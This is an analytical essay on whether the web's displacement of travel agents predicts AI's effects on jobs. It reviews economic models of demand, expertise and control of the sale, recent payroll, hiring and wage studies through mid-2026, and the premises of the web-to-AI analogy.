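The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its projections for AI only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. For travel agents, such evidence came after many of the jobs had gone. The bureau now publishes projections every year instead of every two, which should shorten the delay. Customer service representatives may be an early test. The bureau's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* projects that their numbers will decline over the decade, and the Daily Herald reports that they fell by 4.8 per cent in the year to May 2025.

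## What exposure scores leave out: demand, expertise and control of the sale

The number of jobs for intermediaries depends on more than their exposure to a technology. It also depends on how much customers buy, and on how many of them still buy through a person. A simple identity separates these influences:

employment = size of the market × share of sales that intermediaries handle × labour per handled sale

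The figures below are invented to show how it works.

| | Travel | Real estate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the market | +40% (× 1.40) | +20% (× 1.20) |
| Intermediaries' share of sales | 80% to 30% (× 0.375) | 80% to 88% (× 1.10) |
| Labour per handled sale | −20% (× 0.80) | unchanged (× 1.00) |
| Employment | −58% (× 0.42) | +32% (× 1.32) |

If these travel agents had kept their 80 per cent share, their employment would have risen by 12 per cent, even though each sale took less work. The whole decline comes from customers who stopped using them.

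Exposure scores mainly concern the labour needed for each sale an agent handles. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the best-known score for language models measures time saved on tasks, not jobs lost. Travel agents score roughly 56 per cent. If a tool halves the time needed for that share of their work, labour per sale falls by 28 per cent, and an agency needs 39 per cent more sales to keep all its staff busy. The score doesn't indicate whether those sales will come.

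### The identity with real figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' output figures for travel agencies measure the business agencies handled, so they combine the size of the market with agencies' share of it. For home sales, the National Association of Realtors counted about 5.3 million existing homes sold in both 2001 and 2018, and in its surveys the share of buyers using an agent rose from 69 to 87 per cent.

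| | Business handled | Labour per unit of business | Total labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agencies, 1995–2000 | +16% | −13% | about 0 (hours) |
| Travel agencies, 2000–2002 | −13% | −7% | −19% (hours) |
| Estate agents, 2001 to 2018–19 | +26% | +3% | +30% (payroll jobs) |

For travel agencies, the loss of business after 2000 did more damage than rising productivity.

The estate agents' figures depend on who counts as an agent. Membership of the trade association, which includes the self-employed, rose by about 80 per cent between 2000 and 2019, and the number of members per sale they handled rose by roughly 45 per cent. Commissions are a percentage of the price, so rising house prices made each sale worth more to agents and probably drew in people who sold only a few homes a year.

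No comparable series exists for travel agents' share of all travel sales since 2000. The Hustle cites a survey in which a record 47 per cent of Americans were using travel agents, but someone who books one cruise through an agent and six flights online counts as a user. Website visits are no better as a measure. Fortune reported in 2016 that more travellers were looking at options on online travel agencies' sites without booking there.

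### Bessen on demand

Labour-saving technology can increase employment if sales grow faster than output per worker. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found this in American cotton mills. Output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so mills needed more than three times as much labour. Later the same kind of progress cut jobs. The number of production workers making broadwoven cotton and synthetic fabrics fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011.

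Bessen explains the reversal by demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. In his model each worker produces *A* units, and competition keeps the price at the wage divided by *A*. If customers buy *D*(*p*) units at price *p*, employment is

*L* = *D*(*p*) / *A*, where *p* = *w* / *A*

A one per cent rise in productivity then changes employment by (*ε* − 1) per cent, where *ε* is the demand elasticity. Suppose a machine doubles each worker's output and so halves the price. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy four times as much and employment doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 41 per cent more and employment falls by 29 per cent.

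Elasticity tends to fall as a product gets cheaper. People will pay a high price for their first set of clothes, but they buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. While cloth is expensive, most of its uses are not worth the money, so a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once people have the clothes and curtains they want, a further cut adds few. Bessen's estimates follow this pattern in three industries.

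| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

He calls these estimates very rough. The close fit between his demand curves and the historical data is weaker evidence than it seems, because prices and consumption each moved in one direction for most of the period and many smooth curves would fit. Still, the broad pattern is hard to explain without a large change in how customers responded to price.

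A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) gives a similar result for AI. It models 300 workers and 25 firms, with AI systems applying for the same jobs at 70 per cent of the human wage. When each firm faced a demand elasticity of 1.5, AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points. At an elasticity of 8 the effect was close to zero, because firms grew and put AI into new positions. The parameters are stylised, so the exact size of these effects means little. But people lost work even at elasticities above 1, where Bessen's rule might suggest that jobs would grow. That rule covers technology that makes workers more productive, whereas the AI systems in the simulation fill whole positions.

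### Why cheaper booking did not create work for travel agents

Bessen's rule also assumes either that the product has no close substitute or that the substitute's price, counting the buyer's time, stays fairly steady. Travel agents had a close substitute in direct booking, and the time it took fell sharply. Booking direct had once meant telephoning several airlines, but by 2000 it took a few minutes on a website.

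The web made booking cheaper, but using an agent became more expensive because agents began charging fees as their commission shrank.

Even if airlines had passed on all their savings, the number of trips would have risen only modestly. Abolishing a 10 per cent commission could lower fares by at most 10 per cent. With an assumed price elasticity of 1.5, travellers would then buy about 17 per cent more tickets. That would offset agents losing one sale in seven, but by 2001 the web already had about 31 per cent of air sales to holidaymakers and to business travellers who arranged their own trips.

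Share trading also became much cheaper online, and customers traded more, but they placed the additional trades themselves. Stockbrokers found new work giving advice, which customers bought separately. Jobs therefore depend on demand for whatever the human intermediary still sells, which can move in a different direction from demand for flights or shares.

### Autor and Thompson on expertise

Bessen treats the workers in an industry as interchangeable. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, consider what happens when a machine changes who can do the job. They assume that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that remain, and that experts can do simple tasks but non-experts can't do expert ones.

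If a machine takes over an occupation's simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. Fewer people can do it, so pay rises and employment falls. If the machine takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify, which raises employment and lowers pay. The main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over.

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
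|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them to resolve discrepancies. It also took over inventory clerks' record-keeping and price calculations, which had been the hardest part of their work, and left them to count and stock goods.

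To test the theory on 303 occupations, the two researchers measured expertise by the rarity of the words in each job's task descriptions, rather than by anyone's opinion of the job. They reasoned that specialists need words that other people seldom use. For example, "luminance" is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color" in a collection of 60,000 text samples. A word also scores higher if it appears mostly in one subject.

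They then compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. A language model turned each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so they could match tasks even when the wording had changed. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977.

A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with an 18 per cent rise in pay. A rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation per decade was associated with about 5 per cent lower employment per decade. Independently of expertise, occupations with 10 per cent more tasks had about 14 per cent more jobs and 3 per cent higher pay.

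These comparisons use the tasks that had disappeared by 2018, so nobody could have made them in advance. Another of their tests comes closer to a forecast. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost every task that was routine in 1977. This predicted changes in pay well, but it did not predict employment in the full sample, where the estimate was close to zero. The relationship with employment became strong only when they left out four occupations that had shrunk drastically, including telephone operators. Those are the kind of occupation a forecaster would most want to identify. The test also involves some hindsight, because they used a recent language model to decide which of the 1977 tasks were routine.

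### The theory applied to travel agents and stockbrokers

The web seems to have taken over travel agents' simple work, such as looking up fares and issuing tickets, and left them the complicated trips. If so, the theory predicts fewer agents with better pay. The number of agents did fall, and those who remain earn close to the national median.

Rising expertise could explain some of the 56 per cent drop in payroll jobs between 2000 and 2025, but hardly most of it. On Autor and Thompson's estimate, the expertise of the job would have had to rise by about 0.6 standard deviations a decade to account for the whole drop. The average rise for clerical and administrative jobs was 0.03.

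The job also shows little sign of having become harder to enter. It still typically requires only a high school diploma and some on-the-job training. The trade newsletter traveltechessentialist reports in *#207* that the travel agency Fora has more than 15,000 active advisers, 97 per cent of them new to the profession. Some may sell very little, but stricter entry requirements should have kept many of them out. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that falling employment might sometimes reflect saturated demand instead of a shortage of qualified people. For travel agents, a loss of customers fits the evidence better than either explanation.

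One can also argue that the web removed the agent's expert work. In 1990 agents knew the reservation system's codes and the rules for each fare, and customers did not. If that was the expertise, the theory predicts more agents on lower pay. Fora's recruits fit this prediction, but the payroll count contradicts it. The theory gives opposite forecasts depending on which task counts as expert, so someone has to decide that before making a forecast.

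Stockbrokers are a difficult case too. Online trading took over order-taking, which was simpler than advising clients, so the number of brokers should have fallen. Payroll jobs instead rose by 82 per cent, although household data show a decline since 2014. Brokers also took on new work, such as managing accounts for a yearly fee, and the estimates associate added tasks with more jobs. The new work may well explain the rise in payroll jobs, but that explanation is easy to supply after the fact.

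The measure of expertise probably works poorly for selling. It underrates managers' expertise because their task descriptions use vague phrases such as "prepare plans", and persuading a client is just as easy to describe in everyday words.

Autor uses taxi drivers as an example of work that came to require less expertise. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), their employment rose by 249 per cent between 2000 and 2020 while their wages stagnated, since drivers no longer needed to know the streets. But Uber also got around many cities' limits on taxi licences, so expertise was only one of the barriers to entry that fell. Autor acknowledged that the framework cannot fully predict AI's effects, and he and Thompson say they cannot predict exactly which occupations will thrive.

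### Jobs with few tasks

Imas draws on a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's output is the quality of every task multiplied together, so one bad task spoils the rest. A worker with *h* hours and productivity *a* who divides her time evenly among *n* tasks does each at quality *ah*/*n*. If her employer automates *k* of them at quality *θ*, she can spend longer on the others, and output becomes

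*Y* = *θ*^*k* × (*ah* / (*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

Suppose a worker does four tasks, each at quality 1, and output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. If a machine does two of the tasks at quality *θ*, the worker has twice as long for each of the other two and does them at quality 2. Output is then 4*θ*², which is higher than before as long as the machine is more than half as good as she was. Partial automation can therefore make her more valuable.

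But an employer saves a worker's whole wage only by automating every task in the job, which is easier if there are few of them. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, though consultants have higher exposure scores. A reader of the essay commented that the change could be abrupt, with workers becoming more valuable until their last task is automated.

The number of tasks in an occupation predicts job losses surprisingly well among the test occupations. O*NET lists 8 tasks for travel agents and between 19 and 33 for the others. But reservation agents, who also lost jobs, have 21, more than the 19 for insurance agents. The counts also partly reflect how finely analysts divided the work, and they date from after the web's arrival. And travel agencies lost the whole sale when customers went elsewhere, rather than automating the job one task at a time.

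### Who controls the sale

Airlines could abolish travel agents' commission because they paid it, set the rate, and could sell the same seat themselves. An exposure score leaves out these factors because it rates the agent's tasks, not her contract. The table applies the same considerations to all six test occupations as of about 1995.

| Test occupation | Who paid | Could the payer set the rate and sell directly? | Was a licence usually necessary? | Jobs since about 2000 |
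|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | Airlines and other suppliers | Yes | No | Fell |
| Reservation and ticket agents | Their employer | Yes | No | Fell |
| Loan officers | Their employer | Yes | No | Rose |
| Insurance sales agents | Insurers | Yes | Yes | Rose |
| Real estate agents and brokers | Home sellers | Rarely | Yes | Rose |
| Securities sales agents | Mostly clients | No | Yes | Rose |

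Being paid by the supplier is a poor warning sign on its own, because it applies to five of the six. The payer's power matters more. A few airlines carried most passengers, so when one large airline cut commission and the others followed, agents could not switch to airlines that paid more. A home seller had less power, because agents could steer buyers away from a house that offered less than the usual commission.

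Suppose a forecaster had marked an occupation as in danger if a powerful supplier paid for the work and the law did not require a licence. This rule would have flagged travel agents, reservation agents and loan officers, a list that includes both losers and one false alarm. Picking three of the six occupations at random would include both losers one time in five.

Online brokers could register too, so licences did not keep websites out. In insurance, licences partly protected the number of jobs, because an insurer's own telephone sales staff need them, but they did not protect independent agents who lost customers.

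Control of information may have protected estate agents more than licensing did. When the web arrived, airlines could show their seats to the public without asking travel agents, but estate agents still controlled which homes entered the listing databases. This protection depends on rules that courts and regulators can change, and the 2024 settlement over commissions changed some of them.

Suppliers may use similar power over AI systems that book travel for customers. The newsletter *#207* relays an account of a developer whose AI agent searched Etihad's website for one flight and returned 881,076 fare options. In *#206*, the trade newsletter traveltechessentialist speculates that airlines may increasingly decide which fares and routes to leave open to machines. An airline can withhold a fare from a software intermediary as easily as from a human one.

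### What a forecaster could have known in 1995

Most of the facts about control of the sale were public in 1995, including how much travel agents relied on airline commission, how much it cost the airlines, which sellers needed a licence and who owned the listings. Even without foreseeing Expedia, a forecaster could have seen that travel agents depended on a few companies with a strong reason to stop paying them.

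The objection is that a forecaster could know the facts without knowing which ones would matter. Each yes-or-no feature, such as who pays or whether the seller needs a licence, could be treated as a danger, a protection or irrelevant. Four such features give 3⁴ = 81 possible scoring rules, but only 15 different pairs of losers are possible among six occupations, so somebody who already knows the outcome can probably find a rule that fits it. The rule about suppliers and licences has this weakness too.

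Demand would have been harder to measure. Economists could estimate how air travel responded to fares, but customers had never paid separately for an agent's help, so there were no data on how many would leave when agents started charging $13 for it. A forecaster could have used the 1977 task descriptions to assess expertise, but would still have had to guess which tasks the web would remove.

Supplier control is therefore the most plausible predictor, because a forecaster could have checked it beforehand and it identifies a specific way the jobs could disappear. It is much less useful for predicting when. Airlines had been free to compete on fares since 1978, yet they paid agents more for most of the next seventeen years. A forecaster who applied the rule in 1980 would have told people to avoid an occupation that was about to grow for well over a decade.

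## What employment data show about AI so far

US payroll records up to June 2026 show no general loss of jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. But employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for those occupations, and some companies have advertised fewer junior jobs since late 2025, as AI agents have spread. Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to these changes and whether AI is also holding down pay.

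### Job advertisements and AI agents

A chatbot that answers questions and an agent that carries out a whole job may affect employers differently, but most studies don't distinguish them. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, using records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models. They counted use as agentic when a model's response ended by calling other software, for instance to run code or query a database. Agentic use rose from 8.5 per cent of all use on OpenRouter in September 2025 to 76.8 per cent a year later.

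The economists then estimated how each listed US company's shares moved in weeks when agentic use grew quickly:

share return = α + β × growth in agentic use + γ × market return + error

A company with a high β tends to beat the market in those weeks. Investors may expect it to gain from AI agents, perhaps by spending less on staff. The economists compared the β of 1,784 companies with their job advertisements.

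Companies with a β one standard deviation higher had 2.1 per cent lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months. The gap was 4.7 per cent in the six months after 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent. Before that date, companies with high and low β did not differ significantly. At companies with a higher β, advertisements for non-senior jobs grew 4.5 per cent less, while the difference for senior jobs was close to zero. Exposure to AI use in general made no significant difference once the economists allowed for exposure to agents.

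Much of the gap arose because companies with a low β advertised more jobs. Over the nine months after the release, the quarter of companies with the highest β advertised about 1 per cent fewer jobs than before, and the quarter with the lowest β advertised about 7 per cent more.

Share prices are an indirect way to measure exposure. The Claude Code comparison uses share prices from the 26 weeks before the release, which include the market upheaval over new US tariffs in April 2025. Agentic use on OpenRouter was also growing fast that month, so some companies may have a high β because of the tariffs. The economists compared companies within the same industry and allowed for differences in size and finances, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Companies with a high β were more likely to mention AI agents in later filings to regulators, which supports the measure. Job advertisements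 also don't show how many people a company hired.

### Spending on freelancers

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks spending by companies that were using freelance sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022. The companies were all customers of Ramp, a business payments firm where Stevens works. Freelance sites' share of the companies' spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the companies had stopped paying freelance sites by the second quarter of 2025.

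The companies that had relied most on freelancers spent only three cents more on AI for each dollar less they spent on freelance sites. Stevens takes this as a sign that AI can replace such work cheaply. But the figure for the next most reliant group was 30 cents, so neither is a reliable estimate of what it costs to replace freelance work with AI.

The choice of companies also exaggerates the decline. Companies often hire freelancers for a single project, so those selected because they used freelancers in early 2022 would probably have used fewer three years later even without AI, and the heaviest users had the most room to cut back. Stevens notes that the results don't show what happened to total employment, since companies may have hired other people to run their AI systems. But freelancers are mostly missing from payroll records, so studies of payroll jobs could miss one of AI's earliest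 effects.

### Workers in their early twenties

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It first appeared in August 2025, and a revision a year later extended the data to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by Eloundou's score for exposure to language models.

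Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10 per cent. Young employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth rose by 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample.

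The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or be laid off than other young workers. Travel agencies probably also cut hiring first.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people ask Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task. Where it mostly helped, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

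### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Either could have hurt young applicants for office jobs. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. The table shows how the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths changes when the economists adjust for other features of the occupations.

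| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22–25, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Opportunities to work from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates therefore seem to explain very little. But the measure of sensitivity to rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

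Education is a more serious problem because adjusting for it halves the gap. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, or if demand for graduates weakened for some other reason, the unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect. But if AI is replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

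By mid-2020, during the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. That gain had disappeared by November 2022. The relative decline then continued for more than three years, so it was probably not only a return to normal.

The result is much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing faster than other jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference. ADP's sample also over-represents large firms, so some young people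 may have found similar work at small ones.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, raise another doubt. They used government employment records for 21 states to compare 22- to 24-year-olds with people aged 35 to 44. By late 2025, young workers' employment in industries exposed to generative AI had fallen by about 16 per cent relative to older workers', after subtracting the relative change in other industries. In the same exposed industries, the relative fall was about 15 per cent after the 2001 recession and 18 per cent after the recession of 2008–09, when language models can't have been responsible.

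Young workers in these industries may do badly whenever employers stop hiring. ADP's records show hiring slowing since 2022 for workers of all ages, in both exposed and unexposed jobs, and a hiring freeze does the most harm to people looking for their first job. But employment among older workers in exposed industries has held up recently, whereas after 2001 and 2008 it fell along with that of young workers.

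### New graduates

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by the subject they studied. Among those who studied the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points. Their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. This was true even when the count included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

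Both results can be right. Most graduates did not study the most exposed subjects, and a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu also used the monthly household survey, which includes relatively few recent graduates and so could miss a moderate rise.

### Studies of actual AI use

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 working paper by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, relies on workers' own reports of whether they used AI rather than on exposure scores. It links surveys of about 25,000 Danes in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their earnings and hours. Chatbots had made no measurable difference to either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Meng and Chen cite a 2026 version that also finds no loss of early-career jobs specific to workplaces that adopted AI.

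French data show changes in hiring without a clear fall in jobs. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts have ended too, and changes in total staff at firms that use AI intensively have not differed significantly from those at other firms. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, cites research that found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in Britain.

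Anthropic's 2026 study, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, combines theoretical exposure with records of what people do with Claude. A task counts only if a language model could speed it up and enough people already use Claude for it at work. It gets full weight if Claude does the whole task and half weight if Claude assists. The study found no general rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, but it found signs that fewer young people without jobs were entering those occupations. This agrees with the payroll results, but the measure starts from Eloundou's list of tasks, so it isn't a fully independent check.

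### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs

Employers could also respond to AI by giving smaller pay rises. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a report from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 using Anthropic's data on actual AI use. They estimate that real wage growth in the high-use occupations after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, and they detected no effect on employment.

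The estimated loss is $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That would be 6.7 per cent of a $72,000 salary, so the percentage probably describes how far pay has fallen behind, not how many points its yearly growth has dropped.

The estimated losses were largest for low-paid workers, at 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 per cent for service workers, with no significant effect on top earners. A 24.3 per cent loss in about two years is hard to believe, and the estimate probably depends on a handful of occupations, because few service jobs can involve enough use of Claude to count as highly exposed. Pay for restaurant and warehouse staff also rose unusually fast after the pandemic, so low-paid office workers would have fallen behind them even without AI.

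Other studies give little support to the pay result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay changed similarly in more and less exposed jobs. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew only slightly more slowly in more exposed jobs. Borri and colleagues found no fall in advertised pay at companies more exposed to AI agents. Base pay excludes bonuses, so it could miss some losses. But bonuses matter most to high earners, and Edlich and Slok found no significant loss for them.

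### The Yale index of occupational change

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measures how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole US workforce is changing. It uses a dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × Σ |share of workers in occupation *i* now − share at the start|

Suppose an economy has 50 clerks, 30 sales agents and 20 nurses, and later has 45, 30 and 25. The shares have changed by 5, 0 and 5 percentage points. Half the sum of these changes is 5, so 5 per cent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

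The Yale Budget Lab tracked changes in the mix of jobs since ChatGPT's release and compared them with changes in earlier periods, including the spread of the internet from 1996. In its October 2025 report, the mix had changed about one percentage point more than at the same stage of the internet period. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports the researchers' view that this difference is small and "predates the widespread introduction of AI in the workforce". The researchers' Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, describes the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as broadly stable. The lab's conclusion had not changed by June 2026, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The length of unemployment among people from jobs highly exposed to AI was also stable.

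The index is good evidence against mass displacement, but the collapse of a single occupation would barely change it. Employers cut 35,550 travel agent jobs between 2000 and late 2004, when the US had about 130 million payroll jobs. On its own, this would have moved the index by about 0.03 percentage points. The index also doesn't account for age, so it doesn't change if firms replace young programmers with older ones. And it would stay at zero if every occupation lost the same percentage of its jobs.

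### Why the studies disagree

The studies all find that AI has not caused large job losses across the economy. Most of those that look at young people separately also find weaker hiring of this group in jobs exposed to AI. The studies differ on how much hiring has weakened, whether AI is the cause, and whether pay has fallen.

The choice of exposure score explains less of the disagreement than one might expect, given how poorly the scores agree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other scores. Each time, employment of young workers fell by 10 to 13 per cent in the most exposed fifth and grew in the least exposed fifths. The scores all separate office work from manual work, which may be enough to produce this result. The choice of score matters more for individual companies. After allowing for other features of the companies, Borri and colleagues found that three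 occupational measures, including Eloundou's, predicted little about changes in job advertisements.

The studies conflict partly because they cover different workers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study of the household survey that found no systematic difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites a study by Johnston and Makridis that found employment grew more in exposed sectors up to 2024. Both results cover workers of all ages. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, so their employment can fall while total employment grows.

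The Danish and American results conflict more directly. The Danish study compares workers and workplaces that use AI with ones that don't, while the payroll study compares whole occupations. Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to take clients from a rival, and the rival stops hiring. Accountancy has lost jobs but the firm that adopted AI has not, so comparing adopters with others could miss the loss or even show a gain. Comparing occupations, however, mixes the effect of AI with anything else that happened to office work after 2022. Denmark's employment rules and economy also differ from America's, and the published earnings results predate the wide use of AI agents.

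The studies' different findings on pay probably stem more from their data than from how they measure exposure to AI. Edlich and Slok's Apollo study compares average wages across occupations, while the ADP records also follow individuals who stay with one employer. But hiring fewer low-paid beginners should raise an occupation's average wage, so this change in who is employed can't explain the lower pay in the Apollo study.

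### What the same data would have shown about travel agents

US airlines began taking bookings on their websites in 1996. The AI payroll data through June 2026 cover roughly the same stage as travel agent data through the end of 1999, about three and a half years after those bookings began.

| | Travel agents and the web | Exposed occupations and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1996 | November 2022 |
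| About three and a half years later | Late 1999 | June 2026 |
| Total employment by then | Flat or slightly higher | Up 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth |
| Use of the technology | 7 per cent of travel sales in 2000 | Nearly half of US workers |
| Next four years or so | Payroll jobs fell 29 per cent | Not yet known |

The number of travel agents on payrolls peaked in 2000, four years after the first online airline bookings, and then fell by more than a quarter. Anyone looking only at the total in 2000 would have concluded that the web was not reducing agents' jobs.

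But employment would also have looked steady at first in occupations that survived, such as insurance agents, whose number has almost doubled since 1999. A stable count in the first few years is therefore little reason to expect either a collapse or continued growth.

Hours worked at travel agencies were a better warning sign than the number of agents, because hours were already lagging behind sales by the late 1990s. Today's shortfall in jobs for young workers is a similar sign that employers need fewer new people for the same work, but it is a weaker one because similar shortfalls followed the last two ordinary recessions.

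The comparison in years also leaves out that AI reached far more people than the web did in the same time. By 2000, so few customers had moved online that steady employment was unsurprising. Because AI was used much more widely, the stable employment totals are fairly good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 did not displace many workers.

The employment data are much weaker evidence about AI agents, which accounted for less than a tenth of AI use on OpenRouter as late as September 2025. The payroll data end only nine months later. At the same point after airlines began selling tickets online, the number of travel agency offices in the US was still rising.

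## Does the argument from the web to AI hold?

People who reason from travel agents to AI usually leave most of the argument unstated. Written out, the reassuring version has five premises:

1. AI replaces work in the way the web did.
2. AI spreads at about the pace the web did.
3. Workers who lose their jobs have somewhere else to go.
4. Complex work that depends on trust is a refuge.
5. AI's abilities stay roughly fixed while jobs adjust to them.

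If all five premises hold, AI should shrink a few occupations over a couple of decades while most others adapt and total employment keeps growing. In his warning to software developers, Alderson accepts the first premise but rejects the second. So far, the second has held up better than he suggests. The third and fifth premises are the weakest.

### 1. AI replaces work in the way the web did

On a booking website, customers do the travel agent's work themselves. With an AI agent, they say what they want, and the software searches, compares and pays.

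A travel agency loses the whole booking either way. Gupta and Kumar describe a similar loss inside a company. Suppose software can close the monthly books at 80 per cent of a bookkeeper's quality, and one person can catch the errors made by fifty such systems. The employer then has little reason to keep bookkeepers for the tasks the software does badly.

The analogy is much less reliable for the occupations that the web spared, because self-service takes customers' time and an AI agent could do much of that work for them. Suppose a borrower values her time at $30 an hour and would need 20 hours to arrange a mortgage without a broker. That is $600 worth of her time, so a broker who charges $500 is worth paying. If an AI agent does 18 of those hours, she spends only $60 worth of her time, plus the price of the software. If the software costs less than $40, the broker must offer something else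 worth more than $400 to justify the fee.

Customers' reluctance to do the work themselves probably helped protect loan officers, insurance agents and estate agents. AI weakens that protection but leaves licences and control of the listing databases in place. AI may therefore hurt different occupations from the ones the web hurt.

Suppliers' interests have changed too. Airlines encouraged customers to book on airline websites because this gave them direct contact with passengers, and an AI agent comes between the two again. *Agentic AI Can Book the Trip*, a trade-press article by Saltzman, reports that United has announced it won't let AI agents book its flights. Andrew Jordan of Travelport, which connects airlines to travel agencies, told Mills in *Seeking Value* (2026) that some other airlines have begun limiting traffic from AI systems. He expects the limits to be temporary, but his company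 would profit if they were. The interview is also part of a series presented by Cognizant, a technology firm that works for Travelport.

Online travel agencies may now be the intermediaries with the most to lose. *Cracks Emerge in the Online Travel Agency Oligopoly* (Schaal, 2025), another trade-press article, suggests that AI could upend their business model more than any earlier threat. Little of that damage would show up in the number of human travel agents.

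In most offices the employer decides whether to use AI, and customers may never notice. For those jobs, brokerage clerks, who lost work while brokers gained it, are a better precedent than travel agents.

### 2. AI spreads at about the pace the web did

Alderson argues that AI will bring change faster than the web did because people have adopted it faster. He reports that less than 5 per cent of travel was booked online in 1999, and that more than 40 per cent of Americans were using language models about two and a half years after GPT-4 came out. Among software developers, he reports that use rose from nothing in 2022 to 84 per cent in 2025. His figures are second-hand, but the larger problem is that he compares a share of sales with a share of people, which counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a month as a user.

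The share of work that people do with AI is a closer match for online bookings. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts this at 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025.

| | Online travel booking | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Airlines take bookings on their websites, 1996 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Share of sales or work about three years later | Under 5 per cent of travel sales | 5.7 per cent of work tasks |
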